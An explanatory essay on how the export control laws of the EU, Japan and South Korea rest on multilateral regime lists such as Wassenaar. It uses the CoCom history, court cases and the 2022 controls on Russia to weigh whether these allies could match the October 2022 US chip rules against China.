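# How allied export control laws depend on multilateral lists, and what that meant for matching US chip controls

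## Export control lists, the regimes that write them, and the US chip rules of 2022

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most goods don't need one. Governments require licences mainly for weapons and for dual-use items (goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses), and they publish lists so that companies can check whether their products are covered. The lists of the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States share a large common core, which their governments negotiate with others in four informal groups of states called the multilateral export control regimes.

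| Regime | Began | Subject | Members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear material, equipment and related dual-use items | 48 governments |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons and what goes into them | 42 states and the EU |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction | 35 states |
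| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 states |

*Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a chapter of an online course on non-proliferation, traces the Nuclear Suppliers Group to India's first nuclear test. The Australia Group was formed after the discovery that Iran and Iraq had obtained ingredients for chemical weapons from Western states. Wassenaar is the regime that matters most for chips. Its dual-use list has an electronics category that includes some chipmaking equipment.

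None of the four regimes is a treaty or legally binds its members. Wassenaar's founding text, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), commits members to control every item on the agreed lists, but each member does this through its own legislation and decides alone whether to grant a licence. Russia and Ukraine qualified even that commitment with a footnote saying that they treat the dual-use list as a reference list. A regime list has no legal force for a company until the company's own government writes the entries into national law.

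Changing a regime list is slow. The Wassenaar plenary normally meets once a year, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, and takes all its decisions by consensus, so a single objection (Russia's, for instance) keeps an item off. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the time to add an item at up to three years even in favourable conditions. It also treats the founding text as a ban on controls that single out one country, which seems too strong. The text says that the Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", but it also leaves national measures to national discretion. A member that controls more than the list contains therefore breaks no Wassenaar rule, though its own statute may not allow it.

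### Four kinds of control

Export controls differ in what triggers the need for a licence. In a list-based control, it is the item itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) includes atomic clocks qualified for use in space, so a manufacturer in a country that has adopted the list needs a licence to export one, even if the buyer is a weather service.

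An end-use control requires a licence for an otherwise unrestricted item because of what the buyer will do with it. An ordinary steel valve, for example, needs a licence only if the exporter learns, or the government informs it, that the valve is for a nerve-gas plant. Officials often call this kind of control a catch-all. All four regimes introduced catch-alls, partly because buyers could get round a list by ordering a product just below a technical threshold. These controls fail if nobody knows the intended use, so they depend on intelligence and on how carefully exporters check their customers.

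End-user controls restrict sales to named buyers. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei is on the US Entity List, so an American supplier needs a licence to sell it even ordinary components.

Finally, a services control restricts what a country's citizens or firms may do for a foreign project, whether or not they ship anything controlled. For example, an American engineer needs a licence to repair a foreign-made machine in a foreign missile factory.

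### What the United States could do alone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets US officials use all four kinds without waiting for a regime. The Act's text from before the chip rules, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), gives the President control over exports of items under US jurisdiction and their later shipment from one foreign country to another. Under the Act, the Commerce Department keeps its own list of items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that it judges a threat. The permitted purposes are broad and include limiting another country's military potential, preserving American military superiority and protecting human rights abroad.

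Congress stated a preference for multilateral controls in the Act's statement of policy. It described them as the most effective kind, said that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective, and called for using unilateral controls only to protect specific American interests. But the Act does not require a regime's agreement before the United States imposes a control.

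The power over services is narrower than the power over items. It covers the activities of US persons (citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the country) only when they relate to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects or foreign military intelligence services. In December 2022 Congress widened the last category to foreign military, security or intelligence services, the wording now in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, but did not add commercial chip production to the list.

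On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used these powers against China's chip industry. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages over two weeks, starting that day. Citing urgency, the agency invited public comment only after issuing the rule.

The rule added an entry to the US list for finished chips that meet two conditions. The chip must be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, must be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers exactly meets the second condition (600 × 8 = 4,800), as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Chips of this class are used to train large AI models. The rule also restricted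 items for Chinese supercomputers and extended US licensing to certain foreign-made products through the foreign direct product rule, under which US law can apply to goods made abroad with American technology.

For chipmaking, the agency combined three kinds of control:

- A new list entry required a licence to send specified chipmaking equipment to China.
- A new end-use control covered any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that it was for making chips at an advanced factory in China. "Advanced" meant a factory producing logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below (or with non-planar transistors), NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more, or DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or less.
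- A services control required US persons to get a licence before shipping, arranging the shipment of, or servicing items for such factories, even where the items themselves were outside US jurisdiction.

The end-use control also required a licence from exporters who knew that their semiconductor equipment or materials were for chip production in China but did not know how advanced the factory was. Most applications under the rule faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse them by default. The main exception was for factories in China belonging to companies from the United States or certain partner countries, and the agency would consider applications to supply them case by case.

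Chip production was not among the subjects in the Act, so the agency based the services control on a declaration that supporting advanced chip production in China "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that advanced chips help to model nuclear explosions and missiles, and that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell what a given chip is for. Allen and Goldston call the judgment novel and point out that allied governments had similarly worded services controls tied to weapons of mass destruction, but did not regard chip production as falling under them.

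The agency undertook to replace its unilateral item controls with multilateral ones if a regime later agreed to control the same chips or equipment. A year later it was still extending the unilateral controls. It said in the preamble to a follow-up rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), that the 2022 measures were meant to restrict China's military modernisation.

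### Two machines, one customer

Suppose that in late 2022 a Chinese factory making phone processors at the 14-nanometre generation orders two lithography machines from a manufacturer in an allied country. Lithography machines use light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. One of the machines uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the newest technology. The other, a generation older, uses 193-nanometre light and passes it through a layer of water to improve the image, a technique called immersion.

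The licensing office would begin with the list. Under entry 3.B.1.f of the Wassenaar Arrangement list, a machine of this type is controlled if its light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if its "minimum resolvable feature size" is 45 nanometres or less. The list supplies the formula for that size:

minimum resolvable feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can take in. The EUV machine meets the wavelength test easily, since its light is at about 13.5 nanometres. The immersion machine fails that test because 193 is not shorter than 193. Its numerical aperture is about 1.35, so the formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or roughly 50 nanometres. It would need an aperture of about 1.50 to come under the entry. The older machine is therefore an unlisted item, by a margin of five nanometres. (The formula describes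 a single exposure. By exposing the same layer several times, a factory can print much finer features with an immersion machine, and for that reason the machine is still useful for advanced chips.)

The manufacturer of the EUV machine has to apply for a licence, and the licensing office is free to approve or refuse it. Nine months before the October rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), the trade body of the US chip industry, sent the Commerce Department a survey of how allied governments handled such applications. They generally approved the licence unless something suggested that the item would go to a military programme, a weapons programme or a sanctioned country. They refused only a small fraction of applications, and this was also true of applications for China. EUV was an exception. The association described an informal understanding among Japan, the Netherlands and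 the United States to align their licensing of EUV tools for China, and reported that the Dutch government commonly left applications for advanced equipment unanswered or attached conditions that made the sale pointless. The governments needed no new law to do this, because the item was already on the list.

The manufacturer of the immersion machine could normally ship it without applying for a licence, because unlisted items rarely needed one. An office that wanted to intervene could use its catch-all, which in the EU required evidence that the machine was for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. China has been under an EU arms embargo of uncertain scope since 1989, so the military condition was arguably available, but the office would have had a weak case for applying it to a factory making phone processors. Dutch officials had indicated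 that a customer's presence on the US Entity List might count as a sign of military end use, which would have helped only if this customer was on it. Officials could also press the manufacturer in private, as Japan's trade ministry sometimes did through "administrative guidance", but a company that ignored such advice was not breaking an export control law.

Under the American rule, the same immersion machine would have needed a licence if it was under US jurisdiction, because the factory worked at 14 nanometres. The phones would have made no difference. If the machine was outside US jurisdiction, an American technician would still have needed a licence to service it.

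The government might have been able to give its licensing office the authority it lacked by adding the immersion machine to a national list. The Semiconductor Industry Association survey gives conflicting accounts of whether allied governments had that power. It describes their unilateral powers as much more limited than those of the United States, and its entries for France and Germany state that neither had national authority over unlisted semiconductor items. Yet its general section on the EU states that a member state could control unlisted items for reasons of "public security", which each state may interpret as it sees fit. The survey describes Japan's statute as ambiguous enough to leave officials some discretion, and South Korea's as broad enough for the minister to act without a vote in parliament.

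Allen and Goldston, writing after Japan and the Netherlands had imposed their own controls under existing laws, conclude that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain the allies' reluctance. They find that the allies' powers are much weaker for controls on named companies and on services. Whether allies were unable or unwilling to match the American rules of October 2022 may well depend on the country and the type of control.

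## Why Europe, Japan and South Korea built their laws around agreed lists

Countries began using agreed lists to control exports during the Cold War. In 1949 and 1950 the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a body in Paris that listed goods its members would not freely sell to communist states. *Export Control* (Héau, Maletta and Brockmann) says CoCom aimed to keep Western technology from the Soviet Union, its allies and, from 1957, China, to hold back their arms industries and industrial base. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) treats CoCom as the template for later regimes.

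CoCom's members agreed on a list unanimously, and each wrote it into its own law. If a company wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country, its government might have to take the case to Paris, where any other member could block it. According to CISTEC's *激震・東芝事件から３０年*, a set of slides from a Japanese export control centre, governments used this veto to bargain, holding up other countries' sales until they got their own companies' sales through. Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's licences.

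The United States originally wanted CoCom to be based on a treaty. *Developments in 1988*, a survey of Japanese court decisions in a Waseda University law journal, gives two reasons it dropped the idea. The left was strong in France and Italy, and West European governments feared that a public treaty would start a domestic political fight they might lose. Members also wanted to keep the list secret from the countries it was aimed at. CoCom therefore remained a gentlemen's agreement with no force in international law, and its rules bound a company only through a national statute. Japan and South Korea both used trade statutes written mainly for economic purposes.

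The allies did not fully match American controls even then. Aoi (2016), in *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions*, notes that from the start the United States controlled many items not on the CoCom list, especially those on which it had a near monopoly. In 1952 the United States and its allies created a separate committee, ChinCom, to apply stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union. The allies dropped the extra controls in 1957, but the United States kept its embargo on China into the 1970s.

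### Japan: an economic law with a security use

Japan wrote its law before it joined CoCom. In 1949, under Allied occupation, it enacted the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Control Act to normalise trade and protect its balance of payments. Article 47 made free export the rule and allowed only the minimum restrictions consistent with the Act's purpose. Article 48 let the government require approval for particular goods or destinations, but only as far as necessary for the balance of payments and the sound development of trade and the economy, with no mention of security.

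Japan joined CoCom in 1952. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) enforced the committee's list under Article 48. Until 1969, nobody tested in court whether an economic statute could be used this way.

In November 1968 the organisers of Nikkoten, a Japanese industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai, applied to export about 1,000 exhibits. MITI refused 19 of them because they were on the CoCom list. The organisers tested the refusal in court by suing the state for one million yen.

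The government argued that the refusal did serve the economy, because the other CoCom members would retaliate if Japan broke with CoCom. Japan might lose access to foreign technology, nearly nine-tenths of which came from non-communist countries, and might face new barriers in the United States, which bought more than 30% of its exports.

On 8 July 1969 the Tokyo District Court rejected this argument. It treated the freedom to export as part of the freedom of occupation in Japan's constitution, and so read the exceptions in the Act narrowly. The minister could refuse approval only for purely and directly economic reasons, such as balancing supply and demand. The refusal was unlawful because CoCom's purpose, slowing the growth of communist military strength, was political, even if breaking with CoCom would have had economic costs. The court declined to judge whether Japan should follow CoCom,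 which was a policy choice, and it saw no difficulty in such controls if parliament passed a law for the purpose.

The organisers still lost their claim for damages. The court found no negligence, because the meaning of the Act had been unsettled and the minister had followed a view widely held in government.

MITI carried on as before. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington company that reported on Japan's controls around 1990, calls the ruling almost irrelevant in the long run, because exporters accepted the ministry's authority and rarely questioned its decisions. A defendant convicted of exporting without approval argued before the Supreme Court of Japan (1975) that controls based on the CoCom list violated the constitution, but the court dismissed the appeal without deciding the point because the conviction had nothing to do with that list.

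In 1980 parliament amended the Act to make foreign transactions free in principle. It also added clauses on capital transactions and services that, according to *Developments in 1988*, were entirely for CoCom purposes. The article on goods kept its economic grounds until 1987, though the survey argues that the 1980 clauses made political grounds acceptable throughout the Act. Even so, MITI enforced the CoCom list for at least eleven years under a statute that the only court to rule on the question had found inadequate. This counts against a purely legal explanation of allied restraint, because the ministry imposed the controls it wanted despite doubtful authority, at least while exporters were unwilling to sue.

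A scandal finally changed the wording on goods. In 1979 a Soviet trading organisation approached the Toshiba Machine Company about machines that could control nine axes of movement at once and were used to mill large ship propellers. CoCom's rules and Japanese law both barred the sale. The company declared the machines as simpler two-axis models and shipped four of them between December 1982 and June 1983. In December 1986 a senior Pentagon official asked the Japanese government to investigate, and the affair became public the following spring. American officials linked the machines to the growing difficulty of detecting Soviet submarines.

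Prosecutors could not charge Toshiba Machine over the machines because the three-year time limit had run out. They instead charged it over twelve cutter heads sent to the Soviet customer in 1984 and software that an employee of another trading company had carried in a handbag. In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court found no proof that the machines had harmed international peace and security. Toshiba Machine's lawyers did not challenge the legality of CoCom controls, reportedly to avoid provoking the United States further, so the court did not revisit the Nikkoten question.

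By then parliament had already amended the Act. The Nomos Corporation lists the changes:

- A new ground for control, the maintenance of international peace and security, applied to both goods (Article 48) and technology (Article 25).
- The maximum prison term rose from three years to five, and so did the time limit for prosecution.
- The government could ban an offender from exporting for up to three years, where the limit had been one.
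- Attempted violations became punishable.

MITI also raised its export control staff from 40 to 103 in about a year. *Developments in 1988* records that Japanese critics called the reform an amendment to persuade the United States.

The new wording matters for what Japan could do in 2023 because it did not name CoCom or require that an item be on an agreed list. It required a licence for kinds of goods and destinations that the government would specify by order, on the ground that the exports would obstruct international peace and security. MITI chose to fill the order with items from CoCom and the newer regimes, but the text that the Nomos Corporation quotes would have let it add others.

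### South Korea: a list it had no vote on

South Korea was not a member of CoCom, which hardly mattered for decades because its industry made few of the goods that CoCom controlled. In the 1980s its companies began making advanced goods and seeking customers in China, Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. The United States saw a gap opening in the embargo and pressed Seoul to act. In 1987, as Aoi recounts, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on the protection of strategic goods and technology. South Korea agreed to prevent unauthorised exports to communist countries of items on the CoCom list, which it had no part in writing.

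South Korea put the controls into its general trade law, the Foreign Trade Act. The first rules came in a decree under the Act on 30 June 1987, according to *수출통제제도 전반에 대한 정책적 평가와 제언*, a review of the Korean system. Companies seem to have thought of the controls mainly as a condition for entering communist markets. *戰略物資 輸出統制 制度와 北方交易*, a 1989 guide from the state trade promotion agency KOTRA, covers the memorandum, the domestic rules and what both meant for trade with communist countries.

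Implementation was slow. The certificates that let CoCom members trace a shipment to its declared destination came into use only in 1990, and a 1992 amendment gave the commerce minister power to require permits for strategic goods. According to the Korean review, compliance was very low until May 2003, when the ministry drew up a plan to strengthen the system.

After CoCom closed in 1994, South Korea joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1995, the Australia Group and Wassenaar in 1996, and the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2001. Membership gave it a vote on the lists it applied. It introduced a catch-all control on unlisted goods in 2003, and in 2007 it founded the Korea Strategic Trade Institute, which can determine for exporters whether their goods are on the control list. In 2008 it adopted the EU's numbering system for controlled items.

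The Republic of Korea's *Foreign Trade Act* (2016) remained a law for promoting foreign trade, with the stated purpose of helping the economy grow. Article 10 liberalised exports and imports, and Article 19 required the minister to designate strategic items in accordance with the principles of the international regimes. This tied the law to the regimes more closely than anything in Japan's 1987 wording did. The Act also left some room for other controls, since Article 5 separately let the minister restrict trade in certain circumstances, including war in a partner country.

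### The European Union: one market, two kinds of power

Most West European states had their own laws for carrying out CoCom controls. They needed a common law because they were building a single market, and once goods could move freely between member states, a sensitive item could be exported through whichever had the weakest controls. The Gulf War of 1991 made the problem embarrassing by drawing attention to what companies in Britain, France and Germany had sold to the region. Member states began talks that year and agreed on common dual-use rules in June 1994.

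The talks had to settle who held the power to restrict dual-use exports. Under Article 113 of the Treaty of Rome, trade policy belonged to the European Community, the EU's predecessor in this field. Article 223 let each state protect its essential security interests in arms production and trade. Dual-use items are ordinary traded goods that governments restrict for security reasons, so both the Community and the states could claim the power to control their export. According to Aoi, the governments accepted that dual-use exports fell under trade policy but refused to give up any power over arms.

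Even for dual-use items, the member states wanted to keep the right to decide what to control, Aoi explains. In December 1994 they therefore adopted a licensing regulation under the Community's trade powers but put the list of items in a separate decision under their common foreign policy.

The European Court of Justice ruled on the division of powers between the Community and its member states in October 1995, in two German cases about dual-use goods. In Werner, the authorities had refused a company a licence to export a furnace to Libya. Leifer was a prosecution for unlicensed sales to Iraq. The Court held that a restriction on exporting such goods is a trade measure even if its motive is foreign policy or security. Germany could still apply its own restrictions, because the Community regulation that made exports free as a rule had an exception for public security. The Court read that exception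 to include external security, and it expected national courts to check that a restriction was proportionate.

The rulings settled that the Community had the power, but left states a fairly wide exception. They also weakened the case for keeping the list in a foreign policy decision. In 2000 the governments replaced the two instruments with a single regulation and made the list its Annex I.

Under the version of the regulation in force from 2009, a member state could still keep a national list in addition to Annex I (the basis is now Article 9). Aoi names France, Germany, Italy, Latvia and the United Kingdom as states that controlled additional items. This is hard to reconcile with the Semiconductor Industry Association's entries, which list France and Germany as having no such power over chips. Both had controlled some unlisted items before, so if they lacked authority over chips, EU law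 was probably not the reason.

### Reasons on record at the time

Later writers give several reasons why governments chose to build their control systems on agreed lists, but only some of those reasons appear in documents from the time.

The best-supported explanation is that freedom to export is the legal default. This principle was in Japan's Act in 1949, decided the Nikkoten case and was the starting point in Werner. South Korea's Act has it too. The Nomos Corporation contrasts the Japanese view of exporting as a right with the American view of it as a privilege. *外為法による輸出管理をめぐる論点*, an outline by 田上 and 森本 of disputed points in Japan's law, places the burden of proof on the government when it informs an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence. Officials have no such burden with a listed item, which makes a list attractive.

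But the principle explains only why officials need written grounds for a restriction, not why other countries must first have agreed to those grounds. The Nikkoten court was prepared to accept any list that parliament authorised, and the 1987 Act left the choice of items to the government.

Fair competition among exporters better explains why countries used common lists. If one country restricts a machine alone, its companies lose the sale and the buyer gets the machine elsewhere. The Nikkoten organisers made an early complaint of this kind, saying that only Japan and the United States still kept strictly to CoCom's rules while the other members ignored them to expand their trade. The Japanese government insisted that every member complied. The EU's worry that goods would leave through the member state with the weakest controls was the same argument applied to security.

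Common lists only partly put exporters in different countries on an equal footing. Companies in every member state had to apply for a licence, but governments could decide differently. Aoi reports that one EU country would refuse a sale and another would later license the same product for the same customer. The argument about competition is also weaker where no competitor could take the sale. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, as Allen and Goldston point out, so a Dutch refusal would not send the customer to a rival.

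European governments also wanted controls to be narrow. A panel of the US National Academies that studied European views during the CoCom years found that Europeans supported denying the Soviet bloc truly strategic goods but disagreed with Washington about which goods those were. Europeans also feared that overly broad restrictions would undo the political good trade might do. Under CoCom's unanimity rule, any member government could keep an item off the list by objecting, although the United States could still control the item alone, and often did.

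Legal certainty is a weaker explanation. An exporter can look up a published list, and an agreed list saves a multinational company from checking a different one in each country. But complaints from the time are mostly about how uncertain the agreed lists were. CoCom's decisions were secret. Japan published an edited version of the list mixed in with goods it controlled for other reasons, and the Nikkoten organisers told the court that they still could not see why MITI had refused those 19 exhibits and approved others. *Developments in 1988* questions whether standards this vague could properly support criminal penalties. A British official quoted in a 1991 National Academies report said the lists had been complicated, hard to understand and harder to apply for 40 years, and wanted a new core list of at most 12 categories.

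Certainty became an advantage of the regime lists once governments published them in full. But any clear published list offers the same certainty, because a company can read a national list as easily as an international one.

### Reasons that came later

Agreed lists help shield governments from retaliation, which now usually means retaliation by China. A government that applies an agreed list can tell Beijing that dozens of states control the same item and that it has not singled China out. Allen and Goldston report that Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that were considering joining the American chip controls.

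When allied governments discussed retaliation during the Cold War, they mainly meant retaliation by the United States. Under a 1951 US law, countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid. In the Nikkoten case, Japan's government defended its controls by listing what the United States and other allies might do if it dropped them. American pressure was also a reason for South Korea's memorandum and Japan's 1987 reform. These governments adopted the list partly to avoid punishment by the United States, which had promoted it.

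There is also little sign that CoCom protected its members from the anger of the countries it targeted. Members had agreed to keep the committee's decisions secret, so they could hardly blame it in public. The Nikkoten organisers claimed that China cancelled the Shanghai half of the exhibition because the missing exhibits had angered their Chinese hosts. If so, applying an agreed list did not protect Japan.

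Allied governments could most plausibly have objected to the American rules of October 2022, which named China, on the grounds that their own export controls were meant to prevent proliferation and did not target any single country. Allen and Goldston describe most allied systems as based on multilateral agreements that focus mainly on weapons of mass destruction. This is broadly right about the law in 2022, but the Japanese and South Korean systems began as controls on particular destinations. CoCom was an embargo on a bloc, Japan's 1987 wording provided for controls on exports to specified areas, and the memorandum with South Korea concerned communist destinations.

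According to Evans, the nuclear, chemical and missile regimes introduced the goal of stopping particular weapons from spreading to anyone, and this goal replaced containment as the main justification for export controls as the Cold War ended. The EU's common rules date from these years, so a non-proliferation origin is more plausible for them.

The idea fits Wassenaar least well, because Wassenaar deals with conventional arms. Evans says its purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of the items on its lists. 田上 and 森本 note that no international norm forbids states to develop, own or transfer conventional weapons. A government applying the Wassenaar list therefore has to judge which buyers are dangerous, which requires distinguishing between countries. The nuclear, chemical and missile regimes had worked without a named target since the 1970s and 1980s. But for the kinds of goods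 Wassenaar now covers, the allies aimed their common list at one group of states until CoCom closed in 1994, and for much of that time the group included China.

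## The 2022 controls on Russia: going beyond the lists by other legal routes

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022, seven and a half months before the American chip rules. Within five weeks the EU, Japan and South Korea had restricted exports to Russia of goods on no regime list. Over the next three years they extended the restrictions to steel, bulldozers and rechargeable batteries. They could not have done this through the regimes, because Russia belongs to three of the four and can block any change to their lists. Each used an existing legal power separate from its ordinary list-based controls.

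### The European Union: sanctions instead of export controls

EU sanctions have a different legal basis from EU export controls. The dual-use regulation and its Annex I are trade law, while sanctions begin with a foreign policy decision under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union, which member state governments must adopt unanimously in the Council. A regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union then makes the trade measures binding on companies. The regulation needs only a qualified majority, so a government that wants to stop sanctions has to block the Article 29 decision. Article 215 lets the EU cut or reduce economic relations with particular countries, so a sanctions regulation can name its target and cover any goods the Council chooses.

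The Council of the European Union took both steps on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/327* set the policy, and *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* gave it legal force from the following day. Both amended sanctions from 2014, which already banned dual-use exports to military users in Russia.

The new regulation banned the export of every Annex I item to anyone in Russia, including civilian buyers. It also banned a second list of goods, in its own Annex VII, that "might contribute to Russia's military and technological enhancement". These were mostly electronics, computers, telecoms equipment, sensors, lasers and marine equipment that Annex I did not cover, along with some farm tractors. Officials chose them with partner countries, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance that the European Commission issued in March 2022. The ban covered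 any export of these goods to a buyer in Russia, so officials did not need evidence of how the buyer would use them, whereas the catch-all required such evidence.

The regulation also covered services and named buyers, the areas where Allen and Goldston find allied export control laws weakest. It prohibited technical assistance with the banned goods, including repairs, training and spoken advice, wherever the goods were made. A separate annex named organisations connected to Russia's defence industry and allowed almost no exceptions for them. The services ban was narrower than the one the United States imposed on its citizens in October 2022, because it applied only to help with goods on the EU's own lists.

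The Council of the European Union used the same two steps for Belarus. In February 2025, *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/392* added chromium ores, drone controllers and software for computer-controlled machine tools to the goods banned for military reasons. It banned other goods, including chemical elements and pyrotechnic articles, because they could strengthen Belarusian industry.

### Japan: an approval clause with older roots

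Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act gives the government two ways to restrict exports of goods. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) normally applies the regime lists through licences under Article 48(1), the security clause. Article 48(3) lets the minister require a separate "approval" for particular goods, destinations or transactions when necessary for one of several purposes. Two of these are the economic grounds from 1949 that were at issue in the Nikkoten case. The purposes now also include carrying out treaties and contributing to international efforts for peace.

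Japan's government used contributing to international efforts for peace as the legal ground for its measures against Russia, as METI explains in *外国為替及び外国貿易法に基づく輸出貿易管理令等の改正について* (2022), a briefing on the changes. Article 25(6) of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act provided a similar basis for restricting technology and services. The cabinet agreed on the measures in stages from 26 February and amended the Export Trade Control Order on 11 March, with effect from 18 March. Parliament did not have to pass any legislation. The briefing lists every legal instrument the government changed or created: one cabinet order, two ministerial ordinances, five notices and three circulars.

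The amended order banned exports to Russia and Belarus of goods on the regime lists and goods on a second, general-purpose list, which expressly excluded anything on the regime lists. The second list included computers, telecoms equipment, diesel engines, equipment for making semiconductor devices and integrated circuits, and resists (the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography). Japan was therefore controlling unlisted chipmaking equipment more than six months before the United States issued its rules for China, though only for exports to Russia and Belarus.

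Japan also banned exports of any kind to 49 Russian and two Belarusian organisations, and added 81 more in Russia from 1 April. METI would generally refuse approval, but could make exceptions for purposes such as humanitarian aid and maritime safety. A company with an Article 48(1) licence for goods it had not yet shipped needed a new approval under Article 48(3).

Japan kept using this route. In April 2023 it banned exports to Russia of steel, aluminium and construction machinery, among other goods. In December 2023 it extended the controls to six organisations outside Russia and Belarus, in the United Arab Emirates, Armenia, Syria and Uzbekistan. In January 2025 it extended them again, to goods that could strengthen Russia's industrial base. Each time, METI justified the step as a Japanese contribution to international peace efforts, in light of what other major countries had decided.

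### South Korea: an exemption first, controls three weeks later

South Korea's list of strategic items followed the multilateral regimes, so ordinary goods did not fit easily on it. At the end of February 2022, the government said it would block exports of strategic items to Russia. It was still reviewing what to do about non-strategic items, according to Lee (2022), in *Government Fully Joins Sanctions Against Russia... Export Ban on Strategic Goods (Update)*.

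American rules made South Korea's decision on export controls urgent. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) created two foreign direct product rules, one for Russia as a whole and one for Russian military end users. Under these rules, South Korean companies could need American licences to sell their own products to Russia. The United States exempted countries that had committed to similar controls, but South Korea was not yet one of them.

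South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, met American officials in Washington on 3 March, and the two governments agreed to exempt South Korea from the expanded US restrictions. The Korea Times' *Korea wins exemption from US' expanded export restrictions on Russia* (2022) reports that this brought the number of exempt countries to 33, including the EU's members, Britain and Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition to the List of Countries Excluded From Certain License Requirements* (2022) gave South Korea a full exclusion, effective 4 March, because it had committed to adopt "substantially similar" controls under its own laws. South Korea's first controls on non-strategic goods took effect on 26 March, about three weeks after the exclusion.

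The United States had its own reasons to prefer allied controls. Many countries had built aerospace industries without relying on American tools, so American rules might not reach their products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Announces the Republic of Korea's Partnership on Export Controls for Russia* (2022) explains that a partner's own law could cover such goods and that the partner would contribute enforcement staff.

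South Korea introduced the new controls by extending its catch-all. Its "situational licence" covers non-strategic items that someone might divert to weapons. According to Kim's *Export Controls on '57 Non-Strategic Items' to Russia and Belarus*, the trade ministry amended its public notice on strategic items in March 2022 to require this licence for 57 kinds of goods and technology going to either country. Exporters needed the licence even if they had no reason to suspect the buyer. In practice, the ministry had created a national list for two countries while keeping the legal form of an end-use control.

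The list then grew quickly. This account of the later steps draws on Daum's *South Korea Bans Export of 798 Items*, KED Global's *South Korea tightens export controls to Russia, Belarus* (2024) and the South Korean chapter of Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers.

| In force from | Items added | Total | Examples of additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March 2022 | 57 | 57 | |
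| 28 April 2023 | 741 | 798 | Large machinery, cars, chemical products |
| 24 February 2024 | 682 | 1,159 | Rechargeable batteries, construction machinery, aircraft components |
| 9 September 2024 | 243 | 1,402 | Metal-cutting machines, optical parts, sensors |

The figures for February 2024 do not add up, since the total rose by only 361. Perhaps many of the 682 entries replaced or overlapped with older ones. The total was still 1,402 in September 2026, according to the law firm newsletter *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (Yoon & Yang, 2026).

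The legal basis looks strained for some of these goods. Chambers and Yoon & Yang both describe the situational licence as a control on items that could be diverted to weapons of mass destruction. The Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers* describes a looser test of whether the goods could have military uses. That test is a much better fit for a list that includes cars with engines of two litres or more. Yoon & Yang attribute the list's growth to compliance with the international regimes, but no regime had listed these goods. Chambers says, more plausibly, that South Korea was aligning its Russia controls with those of the United States.

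### Did Russia break the old mould?

In May 2022 two American export control specialists, one of them a former senior Commerce Department official, wrote that the Russia measures had changed what the United States could expect of its allies. For years, they said, allied governments had responded to American proposals for new kinds of controls by saying that their laws reached little beyond the regime lists. They argued that the allies had now shown they could and would change those laws to control unlisted items for strategic reasons, and had built working relationships between enforcement agencies in a few months that would normally have taken years.

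The two specialists wanted to make this permanent through a new regime of technologically advanced democracies that excluded Russia. It would address problems outside the existing regimes' remit, including China's use of civilian technology for its military. Members would need legal authority to control unlisted items, named buyers and end uses for particular countries. In return, the United States would exempt exports from member countries from most of its rules on foreign-made goods, as with the Russia exemptions.

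The allies went well beyond the multilateral lists, and in some areas further than the United States. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its list of industrial goods for Russia and Belarus to more than 2,000 tariff entries, one of its stated aims was to align with partners' controls.

The claim that allies had changed their export control laws is much weaker. The EU left its dual-use regulation unchanged and applied sanctions alongside it. Japan used an existing article of its Act, and South Korea amended a ministerial notice. These governments used existing powers in new ways, but only against Russia, Belarus and organisations connected with the war. The specialists acknowledged that most allies still lacked general authority for country-specific controls, and that applying controls to China would be harder than responding to an invasion. South Korea did not create an explicit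 legal basis for controls independent of the regimes until 2024.
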